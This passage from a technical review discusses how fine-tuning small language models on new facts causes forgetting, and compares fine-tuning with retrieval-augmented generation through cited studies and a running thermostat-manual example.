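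Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Minifinetuning*, developed a related method for small collections of running text. It uses the original model as the teacher but corrects its probabilities just enough that the right token leads by a fixed margin. Suppose the original thermostat model gives "twelve" a probability of 0.5 and the right answer, "nine", 0.02. Ordinary training pushes "nine" towards 1. With a margin of 0.25, minifinetuning sets targets of about 0.50 for "nine" and 0.25 for "twelve", and the probabilities of all the other tokens keep their relative sizes.

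The team trained OpenELM 1.1B, a small Apple model, on 4 million tokens of legal text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Method | Improvement on legal text | Worsening on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16.9% | 0.9% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| Minifinetuning | 13.6% | 0.3% |
| Full fine-tuning with half general text | 14.5% | 0.1% |

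In these experiments, LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning while learning less, contrary to the usual finding. Minifinetuning did almost as well as mixing in general text, without needing any. But perplexity averages over every token, so it can hide lost facts, and the experiments didn't include instruction data. The result supports self-distillation as a way to protect general language ability when data is scarce, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would remember the battery life.

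### Habit, lack of space or interference

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for the forgetting. The first is habit, the behaviour-cloning argument that training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to answer without using its stored knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this explanation because accuracy in their experiment also fell on kinds of question that weren't in the training set. It fell by up to 6 points on those, compared with up to 14 on the kinds that were. The second explanation is capacity, in which new facts take up room and displace old ones. The third is interference, in which learning about one thing disturbs what the model has stored about similar things.

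To test them against each other, the team invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place is in, and the team varied the number of new places from 1,000 to a million.

The damage depended on the place names used in the questions. The model learned all the new facts in every case, but learning a million places with realistic names lowered its score on real places by 39 points, while using identifiers as names lowered it by only 0 to 4 points at every size. Replacing the countries with invented names or random labels made little difference. If habit were the cause, both kinds of place name should do the same damage, because both train the model to answer questions whose answers it hasn't learned.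 If capacity were the cause, a million new facts should do damage whatever the places are called.

The team also built two kinds of name in between by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with random characters. They measured how similar the untrained model's internal states were for the new names and for real cities, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction, and then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

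| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The model's internal states for real places also shifted during training. They moved by about 5% in the first epoch, as the model learned the format, whether the training data used identifiers or realistic names. The shift stayed at that level with identifiers but grew to 11% with realistic names. Self-distillation kept it near 5% even with realistic names.

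This is strong evidence for interference and against a simple lack of space. It is weaker evidence against habit, because a model might learn to guess when it sees an unfamiliar name that looks like a town, but not when it sees a string of random characters. Such a habit would also do more damage with realistic names, although it wouldn't obviously explain why the model then gets Milan wrong, since Milan is a familiar name.

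More importantly, the experiment measures whether the model forgets facts, not whether it invents them. When a customer asks about the non-existent "pollen mode", the model has no stored fact for training to disturb. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Becker and colleagues' evidence that training a model on claims it doesn't know makes it less likely to refuse. Interference could be the main cause of forgetting and habit the main cause of invention, so a company that fixes one problem may still have the other.

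### How learning about Bergadena changes the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity by treating the model's factual memory as one large matrix W. Each subject x has a key k(x), the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and each possible answer y has its own direction u(y). Storing a fact adds the product of its answer and its key to W. The score for an answer is then

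score of y for x = u(y) · W k(x)

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece changes W in such a way that, for any answer y,

change in y's score for Milan = η × [u(y) · (u(Greece) − ū)] × [k(Bergadena) · k(Milan)]

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average direction of the answers the model currently expects for Bergadena. The first bracket is how far the step pushes towards y. The second is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much of that push also applies to Milan.

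Suppose training raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by 2 for Bergadena. If the overlap is 0.7, Greece's relative score also rises by 1.4 for Milan. If Italy was ahead by only 1 for Milan before training, the model now places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, the rise is only 0.2, and the model still places Milan in Italy.

Over many new facts, some of these pushes cancel out and the rest accumulate like random noise. The chance of forgetting a fact then grows as this ratio shrinks:

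m / (η × √(S/d))

The margin m is how far the right answer led before training, d is the length of the keys, and S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old one. This formula fits several of the results. MaybeKnown facts have small margins, so they are easier to lose, and a lower learning rate reduces the damage. Self-distillation works because it acts directly on the scores, while a penalty on the weights limits all changes equally, whether or not they affect Milan. When the team applied the self-distillation penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, the model lost about 3 points. With 76 random tokens it lost 10, as many as with no penalty.

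The formula fails when the measured similarities are used directly. For a million identifiers with a similarity of 0.45, S is at least 200,000, while for 10,000 realistic names it can't exceed 10,000. The identifiers should then cause more forgetting, but they lower the score by at most 4 points, compared with 10 for the realistic names. Perhaps part of the measured similarity is common to all the model's internal states and causes no interference. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, able to predict which of two sets of facts will do more harm but not how much. It also assumes that no two new facts share an answer, which can't be true when 10,000 places are spread across a couple of hundred countries.

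### When every fact of one kind is new

Most domain corpora differ from these experiments in one respect that seems to make things worse. Dang and colleagues invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on texts about 2,000 of them, so that those facts became known, and then fine-tuned it for three epochs on questions about half of that group. In four further versions, they replaced all the questions of one kind with questions about the remaining 1,000 people, whom the model had never come across. The test was always about known people who weren't in the fine-tuning data:

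| Kind of fact tested | All training facts known | All training facts of this kind new |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Subject of study | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy fell by about half or more on the affected kind, but by at most 3.2 points on the other three kinds, which still had known examples in training. On a test of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

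The researchers then replaced only some of the known questions of one kind with new ones. When the other known questions of that kind stayed in the training set, accuracy fell slowly at first. When the researchers removed those too, leaving only new questions of that kind, accuracy dropped sharply even if there were few of them. A few new facts of one kind, with no familiar ones among them, can therefore do more harm than a larger number mixed with familiar ones.

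Real facts gave a similar result. With 500 training questions of each kind, accuracy on one kind fell by 37% in relative terms when its questions covered only new facts. Larger models were no less vulnerable. In the tests on invented people, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B lost 81% and 74% of their accuracy, respectively, on the kind with new facts after one epoch.

The thermostat company is in this position, since every pair about what a light means or how to reset a sensor is new to the model. But fine-tuning should do the most damage to the same kinds of fact about other products, such as what the lights on a rival's thermostat mean. A 1.5-billion-parameter model probably knows few of those facts, and the company may not care if it forgets them.

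To look for a cause inside the model, Dang and colleagues also measured how much weight its attention layers gave to the person's name as it produced the first token of the answer. As the share of new facts rose, both this weight and accuracy fell. The model seems to rely more on the rest of the question, so it answers "Which university did … graduate from?" with some university, regardless of who the person is. This closely resembles the blind guess that Kang and colleagues described, except that here the model is guessing about people it knew.

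With a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers, the model lost much less accuracy on the affected kind and on the Wikidata test. But on the Wikidata test, the weight on the name fell further with the penalty than without it, so neglect of the name can't fully explain the lost accuracy.

The damage also depends more on the wording of a question than on its meaning. In one set of reasoning tasks, the model was trained on new facts with questions such as whether a person's birth year is odd. Its performance on the same tasks fell by 25.6%. It fell by 16.6% on similarly worded questions with a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, but by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in very different words. A company testing what its model has forgotten may therefore miss most of the loss unless it words some test questions like its training questions.

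### Facts with popular answers

Zhang and colleagues asked which old facts a model is most likely to lose. They linked 432,562 facts, checked against Wikidata, into a network where connected facts share a person, place or thing. They then taught models false facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, using 150 question-answer pairs on the false fact and 500 on other subjects. Afterwards they retested facts that the model had previously got right and that were up to five links from the false one.

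In all four models, facts with popular answers were more likely to go wrong. The researchers count an answer as popular if many facts in the network point to it, as they do to the United States. This is compatible with the idea that confidently known facts are safer, because a fact can be obscure even if its answer is famous, such as the fact that a certain small company is based in the United States. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other properties of the facts, such as how common each kind of question is, may explain some of the pattern.

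Similar names explained very little of the damage. The correlation between how similarly two names are spelled and whether the old fact went wrong was only 0.05. The old fact went wrong 63.5% of the time when the names were nearly identical, compared with about 35% when they were dissimilar, but nearly identical names made up less than 1% of the pairs. This qualifies the interference account but doesn't refute it, because Kaplan and colleagues measure similarity in the model's internal states, where two things can be close without sharing any letters. The company therefore can't predict what its model will forget just by reading the names in its manual.

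The experiment is also harsher than an ordinary fine-tuning project. It contradicts something the model believes, whereas most of a product manual contradicts nothing.

### Mixing in facts the model knows

Adding known facts to the training set isn't enough by itself to prevent forgetting. Known facts made up half of Kaplan and colleagues' training set, and the model still lost 15 points. When Pletenev and colleagues added ten known facts for each new one, their model forgot less but learned only about half of the new facts.

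Putting known facts at the end of training seems to help a model retain what it knew. Dang and colleagues trained a model on new facts of all four kinds, followed by known facts. When the known facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy on known people came close to that of a model trained on known facts alone, and accuracy on the Wikidata test was slightly higher. The same data in random order gave worse results. Making known facts only the last 5% still helped considerably, as did a final set of known facts that left out one of the four kinds.

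Gekhman and colleagues left open whether a fine-tuned model has erased a fact or merely fails to produce it. The people in Dang and colleagues' test appeared in neither the new facts nor the final batch, so the final batch can't have retaught the model about them. The model must still have had those facts stored, and brief training on other known facts was enough to bring them back. At least some of what these studies call forgetting is therefore a failure of recall.

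Zhang and colleagues added a self-distillation penalty on 100 known questions, which they call anchors, instead of training on the answers. In one set of runs with Qwen3.5-9B, 79.8% of the tested facts went wrong without anchors, 74.7% with randomly chosen ones and still 68.0% with popular ones. As few as five anchors helped, but the effect varied greatly between tests. On one public set of 100 false facts, popular anchors cut Qwen3.5-9B's error rate from 89.7% to 41.4%, while random anchors raised Gemma-4-31B's from 9.3% to 35.1%.

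When known facts are added to the training data, the best ones to add are probably those the model recalls less reliably. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on HighlyKnown facts, the model got 60.1% of MaybeKnown test questions right. Training only on MaybeKnown facts raised this to 69.9% and hardly affected the HighlyKnown questions. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training only on HighlyKnown facts cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 16% to 5%.

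The thermostat company would need to add 250 known facts to its 1,000 pairs for known facts to make up a fifth of its training data. It could reasonably use questions about batteries, boilers and heating that Qwen2.5-1.5B answers correctly only some of the time, word them like the product questions, and save them for the end of the run. Dang and colleagues tested how this method affects old facts, so the company should also check that the end of training hasn't weakened the new ones.

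## Whether supplying documents at answer time does better

Not training on the thermostat manual is the surest way to keep it from disturbing what the model has already learned. Retrieval (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) leaves the weights unchanged and puts relevant passages in the prompt when a customer asks a question. Many critics of fine-tuning conclude that facts should come from retrieval and only behaviour from training. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), retrieval is now the default for businesses that use models to answer questions about company documents.

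To set this up, the company would cut its manual into passages. A 50,000-token manual makes about 200 passages of 256 tokens. An embedding model, a separate and usually small network, turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When a customer asks why the thermostat is flashing red, the embedding model turns the question into a list too. The software then picks the few passages whose lists are most similar to the question's and puts them in the language model's prompt.

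The direct evidence that retrieval is better for facts and fine-tuning for style is weak. *KnowSLM* (Harbola and Purwar, 2025) found that retrieval gave more accurate answers than fine-tuning, while fine-tuning did moderately well on conversational tone. But the study used a 70-billion-parameter model and only 30 prompts, and another language model judged the answers.

### The same model with and without the text

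The best-known comparison is by Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* They wrote 910 four-option questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the training data of their three 7-billion-parameter models ended. They then trained each model on the relevant Wikipedia text, with or without ten paraphrases of each passage, and compared this with retrieval:

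| Model | Original | Trained on text | Trained with paraphrases | Retrieval only | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval did much better than fine-tuning, but the test favoured it. The fine-tuned models learned from running text, which teaches facts less well than question-answer pairs do. Each question also came from a single passage, so the search had an ideal passage to find. On a second set of tests, Ovadia and colleagues report retrieval scores from the best of five settings for the number of passages. Mistral's score on anatomy ranged from 61.5% to 68.1% across those settings, and the team found no way to predict which would work best.

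Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the thermostat company's own model. They collected 300 news articles from 2025, cut them into 807 passages and had a larger model write 600 questions. For each passage they trained a rank-2 adapter on the MLP layers. They then asked each question with the right adapter attached, with the right passage in the prompt, or with both:

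| Model | Question only | Adapter | Passage in prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 8.5% | 13.5% | 64.2% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 7.2% | 9.2% | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.8% | 20.3% | 69.8% | 77.2% |

The adapter column understates what fine-tuning can do. Each adapter was trained for one epoch on one rewrite of its passage and three question-answer pairs, and every training example included the passage. Zuo and colleagues found that adapters trained that way do badly when the passage is missing. Jan and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on ordinary question-answer pairs, and it scored 38% on reworded questions, which is a fairer estimate. That is still far below 64%, although the two tests used different questions.

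The passage column also shows a best case, because the researchers supplied the right passage instead of searching for it. When they searched Wikipedia for questions from four older benchmarks, giving Qwen2.5-1.5B three retrieved passages raised its average score only from 17.9% to 24.1%.

### Studies in which training did better

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, got the opposite ranking. They built more than 10,000 four-option questions about events in 2024, each meant to require several facts, and tested three models of about 7 billion parameters:

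| Model | Original | Trained on text | Retrieval | Trained on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

The models probably learned fewer facts than the last column suggests, so it is weaker support for fine-tuning on questions and answers than it appears. The team used a low learning rate and put adapters only on attention layers. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only attention layers, their model learned 1% of its new facts.

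Overlap between the training and test questions is one likely explanation. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, both from the same short passages, so many probably ask about the same thing. The trained models also had an added output layer that only picks an option, and it could have learned what correct options written by a language model tend to look like. Training another model on questions about other events would have shown how much of the gain came from such cues. The company can't count on these scores, because a customer who asks about a red light doesn't supply four options to choose from.

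The "trained on text" column may be unfair in the other direction. The reported settings cut training sequences off at 300 tokens, while the articles were split into 1,000-token pieces. If that limit applied here, the models were not trained on most of the text.

In medicine, training beat retrieval more clearly. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B, Google's medical version of it, on 1,273 medical exam questions. MedGemma scored 53.3%, 6.8 points higher than Gemma. Adding retrieved passages didn't significantly improve either model's score. However, Google gave MedGemma far more training than a company can provide with 1,000 question-answer pairs. The retrieved passages also explained answers to a different exam, so they may often have lacked the fact the question needed.

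The form of the retrieved text also matters. In *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*, Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2026) tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on the same medical exam, without training any of them. Textbook passages raised the average score by 3.9 points, while short instructions written by GPT-5 raised it by 10.6 points, from 64.3% to 74.9%.

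Each instruction covered about three similar practice questions and gave the background facts, the steps to follow and the common mistakes. Instructions picked at random lowered the score by 2 points, so the benefit came from having relevant ones. The instructions also didn't simply give away the answers, since with the question hidden, the models picked the right option 38.4% of the time from the instructions and 39.8% from the textbook passages. Of the three parts, only the background facts helped with questions a model got wrong on every attempt.

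Alkiek and colleagues did not compare against a fine-tuned model, but their result suggests a cheap improvement for the thermostat company. It could use a larger model to turn the manual into short notes, one for each kind of problem customers report. Its system would then retrieve those notes instead of raw pages.

### A passage to check, and three ways to fail

With retrieval, staff or customers can read the source passage beside the answer, which they can't do when the model answers from its weights alone. If the answer is nine months but the passage has twelve, they can spot the mistake. Updating is also easy. When the company renames a menu option, it edits one passage, whereas Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often kept using the old name.

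However, the search can return the wrong passage, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* warns that the model will then faithfully quote it. The embedding model probably gives the passages on blinking and steady red lights similar numbers, so the search could easily confuse them. The model's own knowledge offers little protection. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single supplied source at least 94% of the time, even when their training gave them a different answer with high certainty.

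The manual may also have no relevant passage, in which case a search that always returns the closest matches will return something irrelevant. If a customer asks about a blinking purple light, the search will return the passage on the red one, and the model has to distinguish the two and decline to answer. Retrieval therefore doesn't remove the need to teach a model to decline questions the manual doesn't cover.

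Finally, a model may have the right passage and not use it. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, reports that this is the usual outcome for small models. Pandey gave instruction-tuned models passages that contained the answer to each question. On questions the models couldn't answer alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B then got 10.0% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 14.6%. By contrast, Tang and colleagues measured 64% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

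The passages probably explain most of the difference. Pandey counted a passage as containing the answer if the answer's words appeared anywhere in it. His collection held about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet it had such a passage for 76% of the questions. Many of these matches must be coincidences, such as a passage that mentions the right year but is about something else. Those passages don't support the answer, so a model that can't answer from them hasn't failed to use them. About a fifth of Qwen2.5-1.5B's failures were refusals, and some of those may have been the best response available. The scoring was also strict, requiring an exact match.

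Pandey also found that adding passages from an ordinary search made Qwen2.5-1.5B miss 64% of the questions it could answer correctly without them. The prompt was partly responsible, because it told the model to answer from the passages. But in a smaller test with Qwen2.5-3B, telling the model to use the passages only if they helped made almost no difference. It scored 12.5% with that prompt, compared with 19.5% when it had no passages. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an earlier experiment on six models in which an unrelated passage made them drop a known answer more than 60% of the time.

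Whether retrieval pays off overall therefore depends on how much the model already knows. If it knows a share k of the answers, then

net change = (1 − k) × g − k × h

where g is the share of unknown answers that retrieval makes right and h is the share of known answers that it makes wrong. With Pandey's answer-bearing passages, g is 10% and h is 57% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so retrieval helps when k is below 10/67, or about 15%. The model knew 9% of the answers in his test. It would know even less of a new product manual, and g should be much larger when the passages really do explain the answer. For questions about the manual, the company has little to lose. For general questions, such as how a boiler works, it would do better to skip the search.

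### What fine-tuning does to the use of supplied text

The company might want both a fine-tuned model and retrieval. This works only if the fine-tuned model still uses the text in its prompt, and there is some evidence that training can make it use that text less.

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on general instruction data. During training, they gave the models passages that contradicted well-known facts and measured how often the answers followed the passage. For Llama-2 7B, on one set of invented world events, the rate rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training and then gradually declined. Scores on standard benchmarks kept rising during the decline, so a developer watching only those scores would miss it.

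The decline on questions about capitals didn't go away when the researchers removed every training example that mentioned a country or capital, or when they instead kept only the examples that came with a text. It almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the text. One such example might ask which country Lionel Messi plays for and supply an overview of his career. The model can answer from memory, so it can ignore the text.

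Goyal and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to a change in which examples contribute most to the training loss. At first, the loss is highest on examples whose answers are only in the text, so training mostly teaches the model to use the text. Once that loss falls, examples the model could answer from memory account for more of the remaining loss. Relying on memory reduces their loss further, so attention shifts from the text back to the subject of the question. They proved that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, the first training step raises attention to the text and the second lowers it.

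In that simplified model, adding questions that have no text, and whose answers the model has memorised, makes it rely more on memory. Training on an example with a text also stores some of its fact in the weights, so the model needs the text less the next time. The thermostat company's 1,000 pairs have no text, and after ten epochs the fine-tuned model will have memorised many of them. Suppose the battery life later rises from nine months to twelve and a retrieved passage gives the new figure. The theory suggests that the fine-tuned model is more likely than the original to answer "nine", though none of these experiments tested that case.

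Ovadia and colleagues' results come closest to a direct test. All three of their models did worse with retrieval after training on the news text than before it. Llama-2 7B fell from 58.5% to 32.6% after training without paraphrases. The training used running text, so it may have damaged the models' ability to answer questions at all, not just their use of retrieved passages.

Later work suggests the problem is narrower than it first appears. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions. The tuned models were less likely to accept a false fact that was simply swapped into a text, but the difference nearly disappeared when a coherent passage supported the false fact. A manual page is a coherent passage, so tuned models should accept the facts in it about as readily as base models do.

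Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that the ability to read a supplied text survives instruction fine-tuning. They asked models to find a sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. Most instruction-tuned models did worse than their base versions, but only with the chat template, the markers that show which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the hidden sentence's keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. With the template, the models gave less attention to the user's words. To counter this, the team adds a marker to training prompts whose answers depend on the supplied text, then uses the same marker after training whenever the model should attend closely to such a text.

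### Training with the documents in the prompt

A more direct remedy is to train the model on the task it will have to do, which is answering questions with retrieved documents in its prompt. A 2024 method called RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning) does this, and Pandey cites it as evidence that such training greatly improves a model's use of documents.

Tang and colleagues ran a small version of this almost by accident. They wanted to know whether their passage adapters helped by storing facts or just by giving practice at answering questions. As a control, they trained one general adapter on 400 examples, each with a document, a question and an answer. They then tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on two benchmarks that require combining facts, with the correct passages in the prompt:

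| Adapter | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 53.7% |
| One general adapter | 47.3% | 63.0% |
| An adapter for each passage | 40.0% | 67.0% |

The researchers conclude that the gains come mainly from facts stored in the passage adapters. The table doesn't support that for this model, because the general adapter did better than the passage adapters on one benchmark and achieved about 70% of their gain on the other. Their conclusion fits Qwen2.5-7B better, where the general adapter lowered one score by 3 points and raised the other by 6, while the passage adapters raised them by 7 and 13. Small models may have more room to improve at reading a passage. If so, a few hundred examples with documents could be the most useful fine-tuning for the thermostat company.

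Such training can make a model worse at following instructions. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), training Vicuna-7B on examples whose answers depend on a supplied text made its answers more faithful to the text, but its instruction-following scores fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers explain only part of the drop, because scores also fell when answers stayed about the same length. The company should therefore include the greeting and any other required behaviour in these examples, and test those behaviours separately.

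Developers also have to decide what the model should do when a passage contradicts what it learned in training. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds passages with false claims to the training data so that the model learns to follow the text. Goyal and colleagues tried something similar. It helped on biographies, which resembled the added examples, but not on a task about altering famous quotations. In one run, accuracy on ordinary reading questions fell from 76% to 62%.

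*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) has the opposite aim, using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to rely on its own knowledge when a passage is wrong. On questions the model could answer without a passage, this improved accuracy with misleading passages by an average of 22.9% over a standard reinforcement-learning method. That would suit a model that searches the open web, but the thermostat company wrote its manual and wants the model to follow it.

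The company already has most of what it needs for this training. It can put the relevant passage before each of its 1,000 questions, and also pair some questions with a passage that doesn't answer them and a reply saying that the answer isn't there. One or two epochs are probably safer than ten, because a model that has memorised an answer can give it without using the passage. The trained model will depend on the search to find the right passage.

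### Cost, speed and working offline

Putting facts in the weights means each answer takes less computation, because the prompt doesn't have to include documents. In Yang and colleagues' study of multi-fact questions, retrieval added up to four passages of 1,000 tokens each to every prompt, about 200 times as much text as the battery question and its answer. Three passages of 256 tokens each would still be about 40 times as much. On a busy service or a slow device, the saved computation could matter more than a few points of accuracy.

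Avoiding a search index saves much less. With an embedding model that produces 1,024 numbers per passage, like the one in Pandey's study, the index for 200 passages takes up less than a megabyte, compared with about 3 gigabytes for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 16 bits per weight. A device that can run the model offline can almost certainly store the manual and its index too, and a keyword search needs no embedding model.

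Using a separate adapter for each passage gave the best scores on the 2025 news, but it is much less practical. Each rank-2 adapter takes 6.7 megabytes, so 200 would need 1.3 gigabytes. Tang and colleagues also say that loading and swapping adapters makes this method slower in practice than putting the text in the prompt.

The two studies that combined training with retrieval on recent news disagree about whether adding training helps. Compared with retrieval alone, Ovadia and colleagues' models scored 4.5 to 6.5 points lower even when trained on paraphrases, while Tang and colleagues' models scored 6 to 7 points higher. This is probably because the training data differed. Ovadia and colleagues used plain text, which gives no practice at answering from a passage. Tang and colleagues used examples in the same format as the test, each with a document followed by a question and its answer.
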